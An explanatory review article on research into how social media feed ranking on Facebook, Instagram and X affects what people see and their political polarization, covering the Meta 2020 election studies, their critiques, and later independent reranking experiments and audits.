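Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics. The founders of Social Science One, which builds partnerships between companies and academics, had recommended them to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker chose 15 colleagues, drawing on people already involved in Social Science One, and Meta had no veto over their choices. A supplement to one of the project's later papers, *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Pan, Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2026), details the rules.

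From March 2020 the academics proposed research questions, and Meta's researchers commented on whether the designs were workable. Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. In practice, though, Meta's limits went further. Some academics wanted to invent new versions of the feed and test whether they reduced polarization, but Meta refused, Michael Wagner told Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's rapporteur, an observer from outside both teams who sat in on 350 online meetings. Because of the refusal, the experiments only tested ways of removing or reordering what Facebook already offered,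 and none tested a new feed designed to reduce polarization.

Meta kept the data, and its staff wrote the code that extracted it. The academics reviewed and approved that code. They could analyse records without names on Meta's secure system but never had the raw data on their own computers. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys.

Academic lead authors made the final decisions about each paper's analysis and writing. The team registered its plans before it saw any data, but kept them private until the papers came out. Meta could ask for changes only to protect private information or meet its legal obligations. For the paper on deceptive networks, Meta asked the authors to clarify the company's policy on disabling accounts.

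Meta paid for the research. The academics accepted no payment for taking part, but many already had ties to the company. Pan and colleagues list the past connections of 19 academics, nine of whom had received research funding from Meta. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field where the companies own most of the data.

### Large changes in what people saw

Facebook put invitations to take part at the top of people's feeds in August and September 2020. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that about 14.6 million people saw one and 193,880 of them, or 1.3%, agreed. These volunteers spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user. In their main estimates, the researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to volunteer.

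Three experiments changed people's feeds from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while participants answered up to five surveys. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) removed every reshared post from the feeds of a random subset of about 23,000 Facebook users (figure from Princeton SPIA, 2023). *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, it lowered the ranking of everything from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's politics, as far as possible without nearly emptying some people's feeds.

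| On Facebook | Usual ranked feed | Chronological feed | No reshares | Like-minded sources ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of content from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share from the other political side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | (baseline) | up 69% | down 31% | down 28% |
| Time spent on Facebook | (baseline) | down about 21% | down about 5% | no significant change |

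The last column covers a narrower group of untrustworthy sources than the other two, because Nyhan and colleagues counted only sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation.

The chronological feed cut uncivil posts on Facebook by 43%, from a base of about 3% of the feed, but raised political content by 15% and untrustworthy content by more than two-thirds. On Instagram it did not reduce incivility. Twitter's long-running chronological group had seen a slightly higher rate of abusive posts than other users, so the effect of dropping the ranking seems to depend on the platform.

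Removing reshares cut political news by more than half, because most political news on Facebook reaches people through reshares. It cut untrustworthy posts by less than a third, so it also removed a good deal of reliable news. In 2020, Facebook's Anna Stepanov had asked to stop boosting posts likely to travel down long reshare chains. The experiment is the closest public test of her proposal, though it removed reshares instead of only ending the boost.

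Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts from about 143 a day to 92. Posts from the other side replaced some of them, but posts from apolitical and mixed sources replaced more. People also reacted more often to each like-minded post they still saw, which slightly offset the reduction.

The same paper has the best figures so far on filter bubbles. It uses Facebook's own estimates of the politics of every adult American user, whereas the company's 2015 study relied on the small minority who state their politics on their profiles. Like-minded sources supplied half of what the median user saw, and sources from the other side supplied 15%. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from their own side. Pariser was right that feeds lean towards a user's own side, but political content made up only about 7% of the median feed.

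A companion paper, which Iyer summarises, tracked links to political news among 208 million users. Liberal and conservative audiences were more separate in the links they saw than in the links they could have seen, and more separate still in those they clicked or shared. The researchers attributed this to both the ranking and users' own behaviour. Of the widely posted links that fact-checkers rated false, 97% were seen by more conservatives than liberals.

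The most recently published experiment appeared in July 2026. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut users' exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70% on both platforms. A small minority of users saw most of this material, and the average user saw little. In the experiment on like-minded sources, repeat publishers of misinformation supplied 0.76% of the control group's views, or about two posts a day. A 70% cut from that level would remove one or two posts a day, so it may have made little difference to most people's feeds.

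Another experiment tested the effect of leaving the platform altogether. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid 27% of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. They paid the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for one week, so that everybody was paid to stop. The sample included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom had used the platform for more than 15 minutes a day. Use in the six-week group fell by about 83% compared with the control group. People who left Facebook spent about a quarter of their usual Facebook time on Instagram, other social apps and news apps, and they reported getting slightly less political news overall.

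### Little or no change in what people thought

A chronological feed did not significantly reduce polarization, although Guess and colleagues had predicted that it would. Affective polarization, issue positions and political knowledge all changed little. Removing reshares did not significantly change polarization either, though participants knew less about recent news afterwards. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of their registered outcomes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of untrustworthy material.

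How much these null results rule out depends on their precision. For the experiment on like-minded sources, the 16/*d*² rule gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.037 SD for groups of 11,700 people. The researchers could detect an effect as small as 0.019 SD on affective polarization, presumably because they had surveyed everyone beforehand. Seven of their eight main estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. None of the 272 combinations of subgroup and outcome they tested showed a significant effect after they corrected for the number of tests.

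But the study had that precision only for the people who took part. When the researchers weighted the results to represent all Facebook users, they could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more. Workshop participants from the platforms had estimated that a ranking change usually shifts such outcomes by less than 0.05 SD. So the study rules out the strong version of the echo-chamber theory, in which a few months of a less one-sided feed would noticeably moderate people's attitudes, but it cannot rule out an effect as small as those insiders would have expected across the whole population.

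The deactivation experiment came closest to finding an effect on polarization or votes. Staying off Facebook lowered affective polarization by 0.031 SD, and chance alone would produce a difference that large just under 5% of the time. It also shifted reported votes away from Donald Trump by the equivalent of 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden, a shift that chance would produce 1.5% of the time. Either result would count as significant in a study with one outcome, but Allcott and colleagues tested several and had committed in advance to a stricter test. Neither result passed it, although the vote result came close.

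Allcott and colleagues reported both as non-significant, as they had said they would. The 0.031 SD estimate is tiny compared with the differences between individuals, but they note that affective polarization among Americans has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. Five extra weeks without Facebook may therefore have undone about a year and a half of that growth, though the data are also compatible with no effect. The results for issue positions were clearer and rule out a change of more than 0.04 SD in either direction.

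People who deactivated Facebook took part in politics less (by 0.167 SD), mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online, as one might expect after they left the platform where they did those things. Their turnout hardly changed. They identified fewer true news events, such as the plot to kidnap Michigan's governor. They were also less likely to believe some false stories, including the claim that millions of ballots were fraudulent, though this improvement did not pass the stricter test either. People seem to have learned both real news and false stories from Facebook.

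### The 63 emergency changes

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter published in *Science* in September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the 2020 election to hold back false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not mentioned these changes in their report on the chronological feed experiment, although the changes altered the ordinary ranked feed that the comparison group saw.

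Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate the effect of the changes. Untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed showed 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Readers might have concluded from this that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation, but part of the protection was temporary.

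By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could explain nearly half of the gap between the two feeds. The ranked feed showed 59.1% as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had cut that content by 24% for the whole experiment, the ranked feed without them would have shown 0.591 ÷ 0.76, or about 78% as much. The gap would shrink from 41% to 22%. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and about six weeks of the experiment came before the election.

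In their reply, the original authors conceded that their results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed its algorithm in another way, but stood by their findings (Graham, 2024, *Is big tech harming society?*). Meta said it had told the researchers about the changes at the time. If so, both the academics and the company could have included them in the paper. *Science* ran the letter with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). A *Wall Street Journal* report, quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, took the editorial to mean that the emergency measures may have affected the paper's conclusions.

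The project's later work strengthens part of the critics' case. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) traced how posts spread from July 2020 to February 2021. Views of widely shared misinformation fell to almost nothing in the two weeks before the election. Iyer notes that the emergency measures began at about that time. Meta could evidently make large, rapid changes to what people saw.

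The critique mainly concerns what people saw, but it also affects the null results on attitudes. The experiments on reshares and like-minded sources ran at the same time and report the same figures for the usual feed, so they probably share the problem. Nyhan and colleagues measured attitudes only after election day, when the emergency measures were in force. If those measures made the ranked feed milder than usual, any polarizing effect of ordinary ranking would have been harder to detect.

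### What three months with individual users can show

Even with an unchanged comparison group, the experiments could not have detected a system-wide effect. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that they could estimate how five weeks without Facebook affected one person, but not the effect of shutting it down for everyone, which might change which stories news outlets cover. The chronological feed experiment had a similar limitation, because participants still saw posts from friends whose own feeds Facebook was ranking. Any effect MSI had on the tone of political parties and publishers was present in the posts both groups saw.

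Stroud and Tucker said they didn't know why attitudes didn't change. They suggested that three months might be too short, that the platforms had already been around for many years, or that people get their politics from many places besides Facebook. Wagner added that an election campaign is probably the worst time to look for a fall in polarization, and would have liked to start nearly two years earlier. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* reports that researchers who ran a later experiment on X suspected that early use of a ranked feed has lasting effects, so switching it off reverses little.

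Neil Malhotra, one of the lead authors, says in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that social media's role in rising polarization is "potentially overstated", but that it may still have created polarization in the past. The experiments are good evidence about whether chronological feeds or fewer reshares can calm voters within a few months, and anyone who proposes either for that purpose has to explain why it didn't work in 2020. They are much weaker evidence about whether a decade of ranked feeds helped to divide people in the first place.

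Political scientist Kevin Munger doubts that even the narrow results will last. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, he calls the experiments beautiful but argues that platforms change faster than researchers can publish, so findings about them go out of date. The chronological feed experiment on Instagram took place before the app moved heavily towards recommended posts in summer 2021, under pressure from TikTok. By the time the paper came out in 2023, the app had changed a great deal. Scientists normally test whether a result holds in other times and places by repeating the study, but nobody can repeat this one because the 2020 platforms no longer exist and Meta is unlikely to offer such a partnership again.

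Munger is particularly annoyed by the claim near the end of the deactivation paper that the study can "constrain the discussion" of social media and democracy. He asks what people were saying before that they can't say now. A fair answer is that they can no longer say a few weeks away from Facebook during a presidential campaign would greatly reduce Americans' dislike of the other party. But as Munger says, readers wanted to know much more than that.

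In a later article, *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger (2024) argues that governments should regulate these platforms proactively instead of waiting for proof, because nobody understands them well, including the companies that run them. But his point that evidence goes out of date applies equally to evidence of harm and to evidence about which rules work. A regulator who accepts it would have to act on general principles and keep checking whether the rules were still doing any good.

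### How Meta presented the results

The first four papers came out on 27 July 2023. Clegg wrote on Meta's website, in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, that they added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". The word "alone" makes the sentence hard to disagree with. Wagner told Hendrix that nobody serious had claimed social media was the sole cause of polarization, so evidence against that claim was not surprising.

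Clegg acknowledged that the questions were "not fully settled", and he mentioned the finding that liberals and conservatives see largely different political news. But he did not mention how long the experiments lasted or the explanations Stroud and Tucker had offered for the null results. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, told *Science* that the findings made some proposed fixes look less promising than people had hoped. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* contrasts his remark with Clegg's much broader claim.

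Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers, but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly. Stroud and Tucker had hired their own publicists and refused to let the academics meet Meta's. Afterwards *Science* objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner agreed, saying some of Clegg's claims went beyond what the papers and the wider research show. Wagner expected the spin to have little effect on reporters and activists, who already distrust Meta, and more on people who only glance at a headline.

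Graham compares this kind of company-funded research with the tobacco industry's campaign from the 1950s, when cigarette companies paid for selected studies to sustain doubt about the harms of smoking. He says he isn't accusing the academics of misleading anyone, and the comparison fits poorly because the research plans were registered and academics controlled the text. His stronger point is that a platform, unlike a cigarette maker, can change its product in the middle of a study and then promote the results on that same product.

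### "Independence by permission"

Wagner published his assessment in *Science* alongside the first papers. He found the studies rigorous, transparent, ethical and trustworthy, but concluded that the project should not be a model for future research with companies because it was "independence by permission from Meta". The academics could work freely within limits that Meta had set, but they had little means of finding out what lay beyond them.

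The academics on one paper asked Meta for data on who follows whom and understood the answer to be no. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of them mentioned that the data would have been useful, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. Another team in the project was already working with a different form of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a failure to volunteer information. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to offer anything more.

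The order of publication raised a similar doubt. The project planned about 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first. They had told Wagner they thought these were the least likely to find large effects. The academics had their own good reasons to agree, because the experiments were also quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal. The first headlines were about null results, and papers that might have been less flattering to Meta came later.

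The work also took much longer than planned. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the team had meant to release results in summer 2021, but sorting the data took longer than expected and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 extended the project. The deactivation results appeared in May 2024, and a paper on the same participants' emotional state followed in 2025. The paper on untrustworthy sources came out on 29 July 2026, more than five and a half years after the experiment ended.

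Some of that delay came from the rules that protected the academics. Meta's researchers were not supposed to share findings inside the company until a few weeks before publication, so that executives could not interfere. Wagner thought this rule and the slow pace made Meta unlikely to change its platforms in response before the 2024 election.

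## Experiments run without the platforms' cooperation

Researchers can run experiments on feeds without a company's permission. They can't change the ranking software, but with participants' consent they can pay people to change a setting or alter what their browsers display. Three teams have used these methods in large field experiments since 2023. All three found that a feed can change political views or feelings, which the 2020 experiments with Meta had not clearly shown, but the changes were small.

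### Changing a feed from the user's side

The simpler method uses a setting the platform already offers. X users can choose between the ranked "For You" tab and a "Following" tab, which was chronological in 2023. Researchers can randomly assign people to one tab and pay them to stay on it. But they can compare only the feeds the company has built, and they mostly have to rely on participants' own reports that they stayed on their assigned tab.

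A browser extension gives researchers more freedom. When a participant opens X on a computer, X's server sends a batch of posts, which the extension intercepts before the page displays them and forwards to the researchers' own server. That server scores the text of each post with a language model or another classifier and reorders the posts, and the extension passes the new list to the page.

Sending a feed through the researchers' server takes a second or more, and people may use a slower site less, so the delay has to be the same for everyone. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, sent the control group's feeds through the same server without changing them, and set the server to answer after half a second in every condition. They also phased the delay in over each person's first two weeks to avoid driving people away.

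These extensions run in desktop browsers, but most people use social media on their phones. Researchers also see only the posts the platform sent, not all the posts it chose from. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) proposes open platforms as another place to run such experiments. On a network like Bluesky, outsiders can build a feed and offer it to any user, but far fewer people use Bluesky than X or Facebook.

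### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used the settings method in summer 2023. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological tab for about seven weeks and paid $2.50 for keeping to it and returning for a second survey. Of the 4,965 people who returned, about 85% said they had kept to their tab always or most of the time. Where the researchers could check through an extension, the figure was 89%.

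Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment to one of the two feeds let the researchers measure the effect of switching the ranking on for people who started on the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the rest. In the table, a positive number on a political outcome means a more conservative answer.

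| Outcome, in SD | Ranking switched on (580 people, compared with 626 who stayed chronological) | Ranking switched off (1,841 people, compared with 1,918 who stayed ranked) |
|---|---|---|
| All political attitudes combined | +0.124 | +0.017 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 | +0.035 (not significant) |
| Investigations of Trump unacceptable | +0.083 | 0.000 (not significant) |
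| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123 | +0.007 (not significant) |
| Party loyalty and affective polarization | −0.004 (not significant) | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Engagement with X | +0.140 | −0.055 (not significant) |

25% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effect of 0.12 SD is modest. A randomly chosen person from the ranked-feed group would hold more conservative views than one from the chronological group about 53% of the time. The shift seems to have happened mostly among Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to test subgroups reliably.

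The ranking did not make people like the other party less or change which party they supported. An effect larger than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely, based on a calculation from the published figures.

### Why switching the ranking off can miss its effect

Gauthier and colleagues begin their proposed explanation with the posts that the ranking showed people. They used an extension to capture the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would each see on the ranked and chronological tabs. Posts on the ranked tab had nearly five times as many likes on average. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, a larger difference than for liberal posts, which made up 32.0% and 33.0%. Political activists supplied 22% of the chronological feed and 27% of the ranked one, while news organizations supplied 27% and 11%.

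People then followed some of the accounts the ranking had shown them. Those who switched to the ranked feed became 0.18 SD more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear on the chronological tab. The researchers compared the chronological feeds that people in the two groups saw or would have seen. After seven weeks, conservative accounts supplied 60% more posts in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked tab than in those of people who had not.

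A little algebra shows what this does to a switch-off test. Suppose the ranked feed affects people's views in two ways: an amount *c* that lasts only while the ranking is on, and an amount *k* that comes from accounts they have followed because of it and that remains afterwards. Then

$$\text{switching on} = c + k \qquad\qquad \text{switching off} = -c$$

The experiment gives *c* + *k* = 0.124 and −*c* = 0.017, so *c* is close to zero and *k* is about 0.14. If these estimates are right, nearly all of the effect persists after the ranking is switched off, and a test that only switches it off would show almost no effect, however strong the original influence was.

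Most participants in the 2020 Meta experiments had used ranked feeds for years. When Guess and colleagues gave them a chronological feed, they still saw posts from the friends, Pages and groups they already had. Deactivation removes those posts too, and the deactivation experiment by Allcott and colleagues came closer to showing a political effect. Both results fit the explanation that ranking has lasting effects through the accounts it leads people to follow, but nobody has tested this on Facebook.

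The experiment's weak point is the small group that started on the chronological feed. The ranked feed is the default, so these 1,206 people had chosen to leave it. They were older, better educated and likelier to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such traits and the results held, but they concede that an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, might explain both the choice of feed and the reaction to a new one. The algebra above assumes that both groups would react alike. Many of the 1,206 had also presumably seen the ranked feed before they left it, so the experiment did not measure the effect of a first exposure.

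The group was also barely large enough to reliably detect the effect the study found, about 0.12 SD for the combined attitudes. The published interval, 0.04 to 0.21 SD, implies that the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was almost exactly that size. Had the true effect been 0.06 SD, the study would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it, so 0.12 may be an overestimate. Only 556 of these people shared the account names needed to see whom they followed. The switch-off result is more reliable because that half of the experiment had three times as many people. Switching the algorithm off is unlikely to have moved attitudes back to the left by more than about 0.03 SD.

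Independent experts quoted in *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) praised the experiment's design but disagreed about its implications. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, thinks X's ranking promoted whatever drew the most engagement, which in America in 2023 happened to be conservative content. On that view, the same software might push opinion the other way in another country. Gauthier and colleagues think the owner's preferences may matter too. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

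### Moving hostile posts up or down

Experiments that switch a feed setting change the whole feed at once, so they can't isolate which posts matter. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change exposure to only one kind of post. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

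The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. They took part for ten days in the summer of 2024, and their feeds were left unchanged for the first three. A language model then checked each political post for eight attitudes that earlier research had treated as threats to democracy, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The model labelled a post hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. About a third of the political posts were labelled hostile, which was roughly one in ten of all the posts people saw.

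In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, it inserted about 11 extra hostile posts a day that suited the reader's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. X would not supply extra posts, so the researchers took them from other participants' feeds.

The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the 100-degree scale than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The first group also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, by 4 to 5 points out of 100, and the second reported more, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers detected no change in time spent, likes or reposts. Almost three-quarters of participants said they noticed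 no effect on their experience.

Removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more, which is odd. The inserted posts all attacked the reader's opponents, which may have given each one a stronger effect than an average hostile post. The similarity could also come from imprecise estimates. The 95% interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the headline figure. The survey was done the next day, so it can't show whether the effect lasted a week.

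Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team "didn't remove anything", because removal might look like censorship. That is a fair point, but users who stop scrolling early never see a post placed several screens down. The researchers also had to decide which attitudes counted as antidemocratic. That was a value judgment, as was Facebook's decision to give a comment 30 points, though the researchers published theirs.

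### Five rankings on three platforms

The largest independent experiment so far began as a competition. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms that might improve relations between opposing groups, and a panel of academics judged the entries. The organizers tested three of the entries and two rankings of their own on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. They recruited 9,386 Americans and assigned each participant to one of the five rankings or to the platforms' normal feeds. The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the presidential election and the inauguration.

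| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarization, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning upwards | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved insults and moral outrage downwards | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of either party | Lower, not significant |
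| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected average Republicans and Democrats alike to find valuable | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on the user's interests from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

The team had planned in advance to test the pooled result, which was statistically significant at the 5% level. It included a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party. Part of that fall came from people rating their own party less warmly, which is less encouraging than if they had only warmed to the other party. People's trust in others in general also rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

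The researchers found no detectable effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, and empathy across party lines. Knowledge of the news didn't improve either, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

The precise figure for polarization is open to doubt. By the 16/*d*² rule, a study needs about 22,000 people per group to detect an effect of 0.027 SD. The team had fewer than 10,000 in total and compensated by surveying people repeatedly, but only 3,739 answered the last survey. The team also tested ten main outcomes. If the rankings had changed none of them and all ten were independent, at least one would still come out significant by chance about 40% of the time. Three were significant, which is unlikely by chance alone, so the rankings very probably changed something, but the evidence that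 they changed polarization is weaker.

The rankings also made people's experience slightly worse. The treated groups scored 0.038 SD lower on an index of whether users had recently had meaningful connections, learned something useful or seen things that upset them. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the drop. Both added posts to people's feeds from accounts they had not chosen to follow, and Add News also reduced polarization the most. A company that adopted Add News would be giving up some user satisfaction to reduce polarization.

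People spent only about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, and they spent 19 seconds more on X. The companies' own rankings therefore do not always keep people on the site the longest, which weakens the argument that a feed that is better for users must lose money.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a platform gave everyone the new ranking, because politicians and publishers would adapt their posts to it and because the extension did not affect people's phones. Critics made the same argument about the null results from Meta. It is plausible but equally untested here, and people who post would also learn to game whatever a classifier counts as constructive.

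### What "two and a half years of polarization" hides

Stray and colleagues compare the size of the effect with a historical trend. The gap between Americans' ratings of their own party and the other one has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the last four decades, so a fall of 1.5 degrees reverses about two and a half years of growth. Piccardi and colleagues similarly equate their effects with 3 and 3.6 years. The arithmetic is correct, but expressing small effects in years makes them sound large.

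Converting these effects into years of polarization growth gives different results in different units. Allcott and colleagues put long-run growth in affective polarization at 0.021 SD a year, which makes Stray and colleagues' 0.027 SD effect equal to 1.3 years of growth instead of 2.5. The studies also used different measures, since Piccardi and colleagues asked only how people felt about the other party, while Stray and colleagues used the gap between people's feelings about the two parties.

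At 0.6 degrees a year, the gap grew by about 24 degrees over forty years, so an improvement of 1.5 degrees would undo about a sixteenth of that growth. There is no evidence that a second six months would produce another 1.5 degrees. If the new ranking narrows the gap only once and the historical growth continues, the gap will return to its starting size within two and a half years, even with the new ranking still running.

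The experiments also do not show that ranking caused those years of growth, though readers may infer it from the comparison. Adding good journalism to a feed might soften people's attitudes even if the feed had not hardened them, just as exercise can help someone whose illness was not caused by inactivity.

Still, estimates of the effect's size are becoming fairly consistent. An earlier experiment by the economist Ro'ee Levy, who asked people to follow news outlets from the other side on Facebook, reduced the gap by just under one degree. Stray's 0.027 SD is close to the non-significant reduction of 0.031 SD in the 2020 deactivation experiment, although the two studies' headlines were nearly opposite.

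### What X's ranking amplifies

Auditors study what a ranking promotes without measuring its effect on attitudes. Twitter never gave researchers access to users' ranked timelines, so some auditors create automated accounts and record what the platform shows them. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used 20 such accounts to compare ranked and chronological timelines during the 2022 midterm elections. Twitter restricted two of them, leaving 18 to analyse. The accounts never liked or reposted anything, so the study could not measure how the ranking responds to a real person's behaviour, its most important input.

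In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking with real users. They compared the tweets it picked for each person with those a chronological feed would have shown. The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 SD on each measure. Political tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.75 SD more anger. Readers also said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents.

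These much larger numbers can't be compared directly with 0.03 SD. They describe readers' immediate reactions to posts and differences between the posts themselves, whereas the experiments measured people's general attitudes weeks or months later. A feed can be considerably angrier than it would otherwise have been and still barely change its readers' opinions of the other party.

Most audits point to a modest political tilt to the right. Gauthier and colleagues cite research by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, which found that Twitter's ranked feed favoured right-wing content in the years after its introduction in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of which accounts gained visibility on Twitter before Musk renamed it, cites later work that found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors.

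The ranking is also personalized. According to *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), far-left participants saw posts by far-left accounts they followed about 22% more than they otherwise would have, though there were only 51 such participants and the margin of error was wide. A feed can tilt right and still favor the reader's own side. In Gauthier's data, the ranked feed raised the conservative share of Democrats' political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%, but it also promoted activists from each reader's own side.

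In the most recent audit, from August 2026, Epstein and colleagues found that X's feed conflicted with users' stated values, and that the mismatch was worse for left-leaning users, according to *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026). This is consistent with a ranking that favors right-leaning content and counts angry replies as engagement. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that X had since adjusted the ranking and cut "rage bait" to about a tenth of its former level, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home in *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (IT之家, 2026). Outsiders would have to repeat the study to check his claim.

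A month earlier, X had fixed a fault in its recommendation software that may have been filling feeds with posts from accounts users did not follow, as MediaPost reported in *X: Fixed Coding Glitch May Make App Less Of A 'Battleground'* (2026). Some of what auditors measure may therefore be the effect of a bug, which a later audit would not find once the company had fixed it.

### Where the evidence agrees and where it doesn't

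Few researchers now dispute that ranking substantially changes what people see, including how much politics, news and anger appears in their feeds. It is also reasonably clear that changing a feed for a few weeks or months shifts average dislike of the other party by at most a degree or two on a 100-degree scale. The evidence no longer fits the strongest claims on either side, that ranked feeds turn ordinary users into partisans within months or that they have no political influence at all.

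Researchers still disagree about whether the small effects add up over years, and whether lasting changes in who people follow explain Meta's null results. Gauthier's experiment needs repeating on another platform, but that is getting harder because researchers can only measure the effect of switching on a ranking in people who are not already using it. On most large platforms, the ranked feed has been the default for about a decade.

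System-wide effects are the other major gap. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) recreated one on a small scale in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They recruited several hundred people to use a news site they had built, where each visitor's clicks changed the order of articles for later visitors. A click earned an article one point, or 1 + *η* points if the reader also "highlighted" it, a stand-in for liking or sharing. The researchers chose the value of *η*. They could also personalize the site, so that readers on the left, in the centre and on the right each saw an order based on their own group's activity.

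With *η* set at 100, one reader who clicks and highlights an article outweighs 100 readers who only click another. Readers with extreme views highlighted more, so the articles they chose rose to the top, where more moderate readers on the same side saw and clicked them. When the researchers combined a large reward for highlighting with strong personalization, people's reading became more extreme and the two sides' reading moved further apart than on a neutral version of the site. But the site was artificial, and the researchers did not measure whether people's beliefs changed.

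Researchers working independently of the companies did not publish much faster. Piccardi and colleagues released a first version of their paper within about three months of finishing their experiment, but Gauthier and colleagues ran theirs in the summer of 2023 and *Nature* published it in February 2026, a delay about as long as that of the first papers from the Meta partnership. Between Gauthier and colleagues' experiment and its publication, Musk endorsed Trump for president and X released new ranking code.

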